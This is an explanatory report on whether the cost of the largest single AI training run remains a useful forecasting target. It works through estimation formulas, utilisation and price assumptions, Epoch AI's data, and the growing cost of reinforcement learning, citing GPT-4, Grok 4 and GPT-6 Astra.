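# Whether the dollar cost of a single training run is still a useful target for AI forecasts

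## What a single-run dollar milestone measures

A single-run dollar milestone is the first training run to cost a given amount, such as a billion dollars. A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. Since about 2023, executives and analysts have predicted when the first run will cost one billion, ten billion and a hundred billion dollars. They had in mind one very large computation with a clear start and end that produces one model. The leading companies have since moved away from training models this way, so the dollar cost of a single run may no longer be worth forecasting.

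The cost of the largest training run has become a weak proxy for how capable the best models are and for how much a developer spends on making them. It remains a rough guide to who can afford to compete. It is also still useful for testing forecasters, provided that what counts as a run and as its cost is written down beforehand.

### What happens in a training run

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets. In pretraining, the first phase, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. The machines repeat this step over a very large body of text and other data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said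 that a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb and a noun but picks them badly. A somewhat larger one, he said, writes sound sentences but poor paragraphs, and still larger ones learn rarer patterns.

Pretraining produces a base model, from which the developer can make one or more released models. The term "base model" is in everyday use in the industry. For example, when OpenAI was preparing a system code-named Spud in April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* described it as a massive new base model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new pre-train".

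Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a post-training method that steers the model's behaviour with a set of central values and principles instead of a long checklist of forbidden requests (Fortune, 2026). Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run, the computation that produces a released model, which excludes the experiments that led up to it.

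Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* compares 10^27 FLOP to repeating the training run of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, or to keeping an ordinary laptop busy for 30 million years. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a large database of AI models, estimates that the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

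Epoch AI converts a training run's FLOP count to dollars by dividing it by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. A run of fixed size therefore gets cheaper as chips improve, and a billion dollars buys a larger run each year.

### Why spending became something to forecast

Forecasters cared about the cost of training runs because more computation had reliably produced better models. Amodei told Fridman that he first noticed this pattern in 2014 while working on speech recognition at Baidu, where the systems improved whenever he gave them more layers, more data and longer training. In early 2020 he and his colleagues documented the pattern, now known as scaling laws, for language, and later that year for images, video and mathematics. Amodei compared network size, data and training time to the reagents in a chemical reaction,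 which stops if one of them runs out.

Money buys all three, so dollars became a convenient summary. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said his group had measured the trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that they would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. He told the venture capital firm a16z, at a time when he put the most expensive models at about $100 million, that the money pouring in was the biggest factor in progress.

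Spending also grew steadily enough to extrapolate. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) cited a 2022 paper showing that the computation used to train the most capable models doubled roughly every six months. Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author and the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because computation was growing fourfold while efficiency improved 1.3-fold. Epoch's median projection was $140 billion by 2030, with a very wide range, and Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Epoch AI's 2024 cost study, whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

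As long as spending on a training run predicted how much computation it used, and computation predicted the model's ability, a forecast of when the first ten-billion-dollar run would happen was also a rough forecast of when models would reach a certain level of ability.

### Amodei's dates

Amodei has made the best-known statements of this kind. In August 2023, according to Meyer, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In November 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that most frontier companies were operating at "roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three". He expected a few billion in 2025, possibly more than ten billion in 2026, and ambitions to build hundred-billion-dollar clusters by 2027. His ten-billion date had slipped by a year. Since then Anthropic has published its total spending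 but no price for a single run. A commentator in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put its compute and infrastructure expense for all purposes at roughly $18.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026.

It is less clear what the 2024 figures referred to. Amodei began by talking about "models" and ended by talking about "clusters", the large groups of linked chips on which companies train. Data Center Dynamics read his remarks as a forecast about data centres, while Marketing AI Institute's *Inside Anthropic's AI Development* took them to mean that training a single model might cost above $10 billion in 2026.

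The two readings are far apart because a cluster is still used after a run ends. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion, its owner writes it off evenly over four years, and one run occupies it for 100 days. That run's share of the price is about $700 million. Epoch AI's estimates spread the cost of hardware in this way. Poleg's chart of them in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. By these estimates, no run had reached a billion dollars about twenty months after Amodei said most companies were at roughly that scale. Both accounts may still be right, since allowing for a factor of three lowers his figure to about $330 million, and Epoch's estimates are themselves quite uncertain.

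### Four assumptions inside the milestone

Anyone who forecasts the first ten-billion-dollar run assumes that **the run has clear boundaries**, so that the developer's spending from its first day to its last can be added up. GPT-4 came close to this. Leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied, and that Transformer cites, suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The boundaries are harder to draw when a company keeps post-training the same base model for months or splits the work between sites. Company accounts may not settle the question either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

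The milestone also assumes that **the run is mostly pretraining**, which was a safe simplification for years. According to Transformer, each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before it, and the growth came from pretraining. Companies then found that they could get comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost by training an existing base model to reason, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. As companies scaled up this post-training, its cost began to approach that of pretraining. An estimate that covers only pretraining therefore misses a growing part of the cost, but companies seldom publish the information needed to estimate post-training.

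A forecaster also needs one publicly identifiable model to attach the cost to. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Observer describes as two variants of the same underlying model. An analyst could assign the cost of the shared pretraining to Fable, to Mythos, half to each, or in full to both, though the last option counts the same money twice. If a developer never releases the model from a run, there is no public name to attach the cost to, however large it is.

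Finally, **the cost of a run serves as a proxy for the developer's total effort and for the resulting model's ability**. It could be a good proxy for one and a poor proxy for the other. On effort, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that paid for final training runs. On ability, Transformer cites xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" by spending money, which he considered easier than improving algorithms.

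### Four uses of the milestone

People ask different things of the milestone, and it can fail at one task while still serving another.

The most ambitious use of a single-run dollar milestone is to help forecast capabilities. In the Fridman interview, Amodei set out the expected growth in spending and then extrapolated the abilities. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months, and he guessed it would reach 90% within another year. This use depends on the link between cost and ability, which Amodei acknowledged might break. If a hundred-billion-dollar cluster proved too small, he said, developers would need either still more scale or a more efficient method, "shifting the curve". A more efficient method changes what a given sum buys, so a forecaster could date the ten-billion-dollar run correctly and still be badly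 wrong about what the model can do.

Others read the milestone as a **sign of who can afford the frontier**. Lennart Heim, then head of compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for one frontier model could in theory cost more than the output of the US economy. He told Meyer that a developer could justify putting 1% of GDP into one run only if the resulting model were "quite good". This use of the milestone needs only the right order of magnitude, so it matters little if the boundaries of a run's cost are unclear. But the run is a small part of the cost of competing at the frontier. Many companies and governments could afford a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Far fewer could match the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with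 $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The number of chips a company can spare also limits the size of a training run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, so he thought that committing them to one run "would be pretty irresponsible", whatever the company's budget.

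A dollar figure can also trigger legal duties, if a legislature imposes them on any developer whose run costs more than a set amount. The definition of a run then matters a great deal, because the developer has to know whether it has crossed the line, preferably before the run ends, and has a motive to define the run narrowly. Forecasting how many models will cross the line may be more important than forecasting when the first one will, because the number above a fixed line grows quickly. Epoch AI, extrapolating from the trend at the time, expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A line fixed in dollars would catch fewer new models than one fixed in FLOP, since falling chip prices let developers do more computation before they reach it.

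Finally, the milestone can test a forecaster's record. This works even if cost does not track ability, but it requires exact wording and public evidence, and Amodei's statements are hard to score without them. If a model's price means hardware cost spread over the life of the chips, his suggestion of a $10 billion model by 2025 was more than ten times too high by Epoch's estimates. A $10 billion run in 2026 would have taken more than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year, including the cost of serving customers. However, he was speaking of frontier companies in general, and another developer may have spent more on a run. If he meant the price of the cluster, neither comparison counts against him. He also hedged both statements with "may".

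By February 2026 Amodei was using a different unit, dollars of compute per year. Discussing how much capacity Anthropic dared to reserve, he said, "I can't buy $1 trillion a year of compute in 2027" (Fortune, 2026).

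## How the cost of one training run is estimated

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Analysts first calculate how many GPU-hours the run used, either from the number of operations it performed or from the number of chips and how long they were used. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip most companies use for training. Analysts then multiply the GPU-hours by an hourly price to get the cost.

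### Starting from the operations

To price the models of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used Epoch AI's conversion from FLOP to dollars, which in full is:

> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. The chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation. Utilisation scales that speed down, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

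Suppose a training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H800. At a utilisation of 0.35, each chip completes about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 400 million GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, it costs about $0.6 billion. At a utilisation of 0.15, the same run needs about 940 million GPU-hours, and at $3 an hour it costs about $2.8 billion. The two estimates fall on either side of a billion dollars, although only the assumed utilisation and hourly price differ.

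Denain and Wu used these utilisation and price ranges for pretraining. They treated the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles and drew 50,000 random combinations. If the FLOP count of the hypothetical run is exactly right and the two quantities vary independently, the median cost is about $1.3 billion, and four-fifths of the draws fall between roughly $0.75 billion and $2.25 billion. About a quarter fall below $1 billion, so a forecaster could know a run's FLOP count exactly and still be unsure whether it had passed the milestone.

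Denain and Wu picked a low utilisation range because the H800 has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. For large runs in general, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical utilisation of 30 to 50%, which would put the hypothetical run between about $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion. Training with shorter, less precise numbers can lower the estimate. In an eight-bit format, the H800's peak rises to 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which cuts the estimate by about a third if utilisation stays the same. Reinforcement learning raises the estimate because it keeps chips less busy than pretraining does.

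The FLOP count also has to be estimated. Analysts who know a model's design can count the operations directly. For the usual kind of language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time, only those active weights count. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical model with 4 trillion active weights and 2,000 trillion training tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

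Epoch AI prefers this direct count because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. When a developer keeps the design secret, Epoch instead multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation. For example, an early OpenAI image model took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, which comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 0.3.

An analyst who has multiplied chip-hours by utilisation to get FLOP must divide by the same utilisation to get back to chip-hours, or the price estimate will be wrong. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 show how large the error can be. Epoch estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the hypothetical run above. Extrapolating from what it knew about Grok-3, it also estimates 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. The FLOP and chip-hour figures together imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their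 16-bit peak. Someone who took only the FLOP figure and applied Denain and Wu's utilisation range would get 400 to 940 million hours and a bill of up to $2.8 billion.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence grade. Epoch is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate if the grade is "confident", a factor of 10 if it is "likely" and a factor of 31 if it is "speculative". GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the running time.

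### Starting from the chips

The other formula is shorter:

> cost = number of chips × hours × price per GPU-hour

The analyst needs to know the size of the cluster and the length of the run, but not the number of operations or the utilisation, because a developer pays for a chip whether it is busy or idle. Companies are more willing to publicise the size of their clusters than the length of their runs.

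Epoch AI used this method for a large OpenAI run in its estimate of the company's compute spending. It estimated, partly from satellite images, that the cluster at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It also estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and cost $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The lowest values together give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, a ninefold range even though the site is known.

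GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a better starting point. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the run as its largest ever and said it took place at its Stargate site in Texas.

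Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number. He must have meant GPUs, as in PC Gamer's headline, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), although the article's text refers to 100,000 server racks. Racks of this type hold 72 GPUs each, and by Epoch AI's figures 51,000 racks would draw ten gigawatts. A hundred thousand would draw about twenty, while the largest data centre Epoch knows of has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

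OpenAI has disclosed the chip count but not the running time. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was "not talking about the internal details", and gave neither a duration nor a cost. The durations in the table below are therefore assumptions, as is the price range of $2 to $4 per chip per hour. Epoch AI took about $2 as the market rate for an H100, and Astra's newer chips probably rent for more.

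| Assumed duration | GPU-hours on 100,000 chips | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 240 million | $0.48 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 200 days | 480 million | $0.96 billion | $1.92 billion |

A cost estimate can reasonably assume a training run of either about 100 or about 200 days. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI assumed about 100 days for the hypothetical run in its article on decentralised training. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days, so developers can make runs much larger without making them longer. But Epoch AI has also found that training times grow by a factor of about 1.2 a year, and four years of such growth from GPT-4 gives roughly 200 days.

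Two of the four estimates in the table are just under a billion dollars. The chip count, "more than 100,000", is a minimum, and about 4,200 more chips would put both estimates over a billion. It is also unclear whether every chip was used for Astra from beginning to end, or whether Brockman's "run" includes post-training. He said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, but not at which stage.

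The chip count also allows a rough check on the size of the run. Epoch AI assumed that 3.7 million GPUs in racks of this kind could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. On the same assumptions, 100,000 GPUs would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, between two and three times the compute used to train Grok 4. To convert this number into a cost, the first formula needs the peak speed of the chips that did the training. Using the H800's peak speed would give $1.6 billion to $7.6 billion, several times too much, because the newer chips do far more work in an hour.

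### What the hourly price includes

The hourly price used so far is a market rent. Developers that own their chips pay a different amount, and the difference can move a run across a cost milestone more easily than any error in the number of GPU-hours. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University, priced the same runs in three ways.

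The study's preferred measure is the amortised cost of hardware and energy, which charges a run only for the value the chips lose while it occupies them. The calculation starts with what the developer paid per chip, including a share of the servers and about 23% extra for the network that joins them. It then reduces that price for age, since better chips keep arriving. A chip that has been on the market for a year is worth about 72% of its purchase price when the run starts. After that:

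> amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and the hardware loses value at a yearly rate of 0.32. Electricity is an additional cost, equal to the product of the price per kilowatt-hour, the power each chip draws, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the number of chip-hours.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million. If the chips had been on the market for two years when the run began, they would have been worth about $420 million and would have lost about $35 million of that value over the 95-day run. Adding electricity brings the total close to the study's estimate of $40 million for GPT-4's amortised cost. A new cluster would have lost about twice as much value, so a developer can lower the amortised cost of a run by using older chips.

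The second price is **cloud rental**, the GPU-hours multiplied by what a cloud provider would charge per hour. It is easy to calculate and covers electricity, networking and the provider's margin. The study's cloud estimates were on average about twice as high as its amortised ones. Cottier and colleagues think rental prices overstate what frontier developers pay, since most own their hardware or have private deals.

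Finally, an analyst can count the **full purchase price of the cluster**, which is 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues consider the purchase price the right measure of the capital a company needs to enter the field, and the amortised cost the right measure for the economics of training a model and selling access to it.

The three prices reach the same milestone in different years. The study found that amortised costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and the other two by a factor of about 2.5. The dates in the last column assume those rates continue from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

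| Price basis | Cost of GPT-4 | Trend reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | End of 2026 |
| Cloud rental | About $80 million, at twice the amortised cost | End of 2025 |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | Mid-2023 |

If a forecast of "the first billion-dollar training run" has no stated price basis, it can be off by three and a half years even if its assumptions about AI are correct.

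Whether Astra has reached the first milestone also depends on which cost is counted. The estimates of $0.48 billion to $1.92 billion use rental prices. If Astra's amortised cost is half its rental cost, as it was on average in the study, all four estimates fall below the first milestone of a billion dollars. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data centre, a 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at $35 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, a site for 100,000 of Astra's GPUs would cost between $8 billion and $9 billion, which is close to the second milestone.

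### The 2024 projection and the database since

Epoch AI's projection of a billion-dollar run by 2027 comes from the same study. The projection extends the 2.4-fold annual growth in amortised cost since 2016. The study's first summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, covered 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The current version of the paper uses 41 models and finds the same growth rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

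A forecast date depends heavily on where in that interval the growth rate falls. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost reaches $1 billion in the spring of 2026 if it grows 2.9 times a year, but not until late 2027 if it grows 2.0 times a year. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips raises the estimated rate to about three times a year. The researchers had to estimate the cost of those chips because Google does not sell them. The $40 million figure is also uncertain, because it relies on a speculative estimate by Epoch of GPT-4's compute.

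Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B from the first experiments onwards. Pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49% of the total. They estimated this pay by counting the contributors named on each model's paper (25 for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4), assuming that most had worked on the model only part of the time, and applying typical pay at AI companies. Neither formula above includes staff pay, because it does not depend on how long the final run takes. The formulas also leave out the computation used for experiments, which Denain and Wu estimate costs more than the final runs.

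As of early December 2026, Epoch AI still puts the growth in training costs at 2.4 times a year. The most expensive model in its table is Grok 4, at $500 million in 2023 dollars. The trend from GPT-4 implied a cost of only about $300 million by July 2025, when xAI released the model. If costs had kept growing at the same rate from Grok 4, a run would have reached $1 billion by the spring of 2026, but the table contains none that expensive.

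This is weak evidence that no such run has taken place. The table does not include GPT-6 Astra, any OpenAI model after GPT-4, any Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, or any Anthropic model. Grok 4 has the highest training cost that Epoch AI has published, but several of the companies most likely to exceed it have disclosed too little for an estimate.

The table also shows that a model trained with more computation can cost less. Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $30 million, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million. Google makes its own chips, and Cottier and colleagues think this costs it less than buying other companies' hardware. A company in that position could train the largest model in the world without setting a cost record.

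Anyone who settles a forecast with Epoch's data also has to choose a measure of cost. The copy of the database described in DataHub's *API Access* has separate fields for cost in 2023 dollars, cost at cloud prices and up-front hardware cost.

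## Reinforcement learning as a second large expense

The estimates so far treat a training run as one kind of work with a single utilisation rate. Once RL makes up much of a run, the same number of FLOP can cost several times as much, so a run can be the most expensive to date without using the most computation.

### What happens in an RL phase

RL repeats a short cycle many times. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes the version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. The model writes from a few to several hundred answers to a question, and a checker scores each one. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well, and the updated model starts on the next questions.

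The checker depends on the task. In mathematics it compares the answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing or medical advice, developers have a second model grade the attempts against a written rubric. Running that second model also requires chips.

Most of this work is the same as serving customers. In pretraining the text already exists, so the chips can process every token of a passage at once. In RL the model has to write its answers one token at a time, as it does when a user asks it something. Engineers call this inference, and it leaves chips waiting for their memory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who worked on chip design at Google and now runs the chip start-up MatX, explained why with two estimates of the time it takes to write the next token of every answer in progress:

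> arithmetic time ≈ answers in progress × active weights ÷ chip speed
>
> memory time ≈ (all weights + answers in progress × stored context per answer) ÷ memory speed

Each step takes at least as long as the slower of two operations, fetching the weights and doing the arithmetic. Developers generate many answers together so that one fetch serves all of them, and Pope said that the economics can be a thousand times worse if they don't. His example was DeepSeek V3, which has about 700 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. If each weight takes up one byte, and the chips can do 200 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, fetching all the weights takes as long as 140 trillion operations. A token needs only about 74 billion operations, two for each active weight. The chips would therefore have to generate about 1,900 answers at once before the arithmetic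 took as long as fetching the weights.

For every new token, the chips fetch the stored context, the record of everything written so far in that answer. This record grows with the answer, and generating more answers at once does not reduce the fetching each one needs. Reasoning models write very long answers, so they spend much of their time on this fetching.

A FLOP count doesn't show how much time goes into generating tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six. If the model trains on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But if the chips run at 3% of peak speed while generating and 30% while training, generation takes more than three-quarters of the time, and the reinforcement learning phase as a whole runs at about 9% of peak.

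Patel and Kourabi list further causes of idle time. Some answers take much longer than others, and chips that finish early wait for the last one. After each update, the system has to send the new weights to every machine that generates answers. Many tasks also run in an environment, which is software such as a web browser or a test suite in which the model acts and sees the result. Most environments run on ordinary processors in separate servers, so a slow environment holds up the expensive chips. Tasks in which the model operates a computer can last several hours, and longer tasks slow every cycle.

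### What a FLOP of RL costs

In the formula, cost is inversely proportional to utilisation. On H800s at $2 an hour, a phase of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $0.56 billion at a utilisation of 0.25, a reasonable figure for pretraining, and about $2.8 billion at 0.05.

Outsiders do not know the right utilisation for RL. Denain and Wu assume 0.05 to 0.20 in their main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix describing their simulation, and they do not explain the difference. The table applies the ends of both ranges to the same phase.

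| Assumed utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (pretraining) | 280 million | $0.56 billion | 4 months |
| 0.20 (RL, top of the range in the text) | 350 million | $0.70 billion | 5 months |
| 0.10 (RL, top of the range in the appendix) | 700 million | $1.4 billion | 10 months |
| 0.05 (RL, bottom of the range in the text) | 1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | 19 months |
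| 0.01 (RL, bottom of the range in the appendix) | 7 billion | $14 billion | 8 years |

The last row is unrealistic because no developer would spend eight years on one phase. A utilisation of 0.01 can therefore only describe much smaller runs. Even at 0.05, the phase would occupy 100,000 chips for more than a year and a half. A developer that wants this much RL has to get more chips or use them more efficiently.

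The choice of range also changes the typical price. Under the log-normal distribution that Denain and Wu assume, the median is about 0.03 for the range in the appendix and would be 0.10 for the range in the text, compared with about 0.23 for their pretraining range. A FLOP of RL therefore costs about seven times as much as a FLOP of pretraining under the appendix's range, and a little over twice as much under the text's.

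These figures are for the H800, and newer hardware should do better. Patel and Kourabi expect Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GPUs, which share memory, to allow more attempts per question and handle long tasks more easily. Better software helps too, so a ratio that holds for one year's RL runs may be wrong for the next.

GPU-hours don't measure all of the expense. Environments also need servers with ordinary processors, and companies pay people with doctorates in science and engineering to write questions that are difficult for the model but not impossible. According to Patel and Kourabi, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage for its Qwen model, and they think selecting those pairs took substantial compute. However, they know of at least one company that generates training data on its customer-serving chips when few customers are using them. The company would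 have paid for those chips anyway, so an estimate at market rent would overstate what this data cost.

Safety monitoring now adds to the cost of RL as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that inspects the model's internal activity at every token it writes and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all tool-using RL training of its most capable models, and puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored. If an RL run spent $1 billion on generating answers, monitoring would add about $200 million, which an estimate based on the model's own FLOP would leave out.

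### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. After hundredfold jumps in training compute between earlier generations, observers expected GPT-5 to use more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less, although OpenAI has published neither figure.

Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Researchers then found ways to use much more RL effectively, by training models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training started from such a small base. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

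Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers, which are not estimates of what OpenAI spent. A model in the old style might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match it, so the cost of the final training run falls from $202 million to $22 million. In a footnote, Epoch AI says it expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. It also warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

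The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't use a larger one. It could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until its total matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training needs a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also needs good tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

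A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI considers this a possible motive but is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

OpenAI's total spending on model development rose in the year that its flagship's final training run shrank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, an increase of about 80%, based on projections reported by The Information, a technology news outlet. The 2024 figure includes $2 billion that depends on Epoch's guess about how OpenAI spreads the price of research hardware over time, but the direction is clear enough. Anyone who judged OpenAI's effort by the cost of that run would have concluded that the company was cutting back.

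Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a phase that starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute matches it in eight months and is ten times as large four months later. After that, further increases in RL raise the total cost almost in proportion. Epoch therefore predicted that growth would slow within about a year and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It allowed that a shortage of pretraining data or of good RL tasks could prevent this.

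OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest-ever training run fits the prediction, and larger pretraining runs did return in 2026. But OpenAI has not published RL's share of the work. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without giving a cost or FLOP count. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. If those models graded Astra's attempts, the cost of running them should also count toward the cost of training.

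### How large the RL share has become

In June 2025 Patel and Kourabi still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining, and expected RL to occupy only tens of thousands of GPUs that year. A month later xAI released Grok 4. The company said in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier effort. The Information's Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took this to mean that xAI had used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

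xAI did not say what share of Grok 4's compute went to RL, though observers often put it at half. "Half" can mean very different things depending on whether one counts FLOP or the hours chips were in use. The table uses the typical utilisations from Denain and Wu's ranges, 0.23 for pretraining and either 0.10 or 0.03 for RL.

| If the two phases were equal in | RL's share of the dollars | RL's share of the FLOP |
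|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 50% | 30% or 12% |
| FLOP | 70% or 88% | 50% |

Equal GPU-hours is the more natural reading, because companies plan cluster use in chips and weeks. RL would then account for about $245 million of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole run.

If the chips spent half of their hours on RL at 10% of peak, they would have had to spend the other half above 100% to reach the average utilisation of about 57% that Epoch's FLOP and GPU-hour estimates imply. RL may have taken well under half of the hours, xAI may have used eight-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch says that xAI's statements are often vague and that its own figures are very uncertain. There is therefore no reliable split between pretraining and RL for the most expensive model in Epoch's database.

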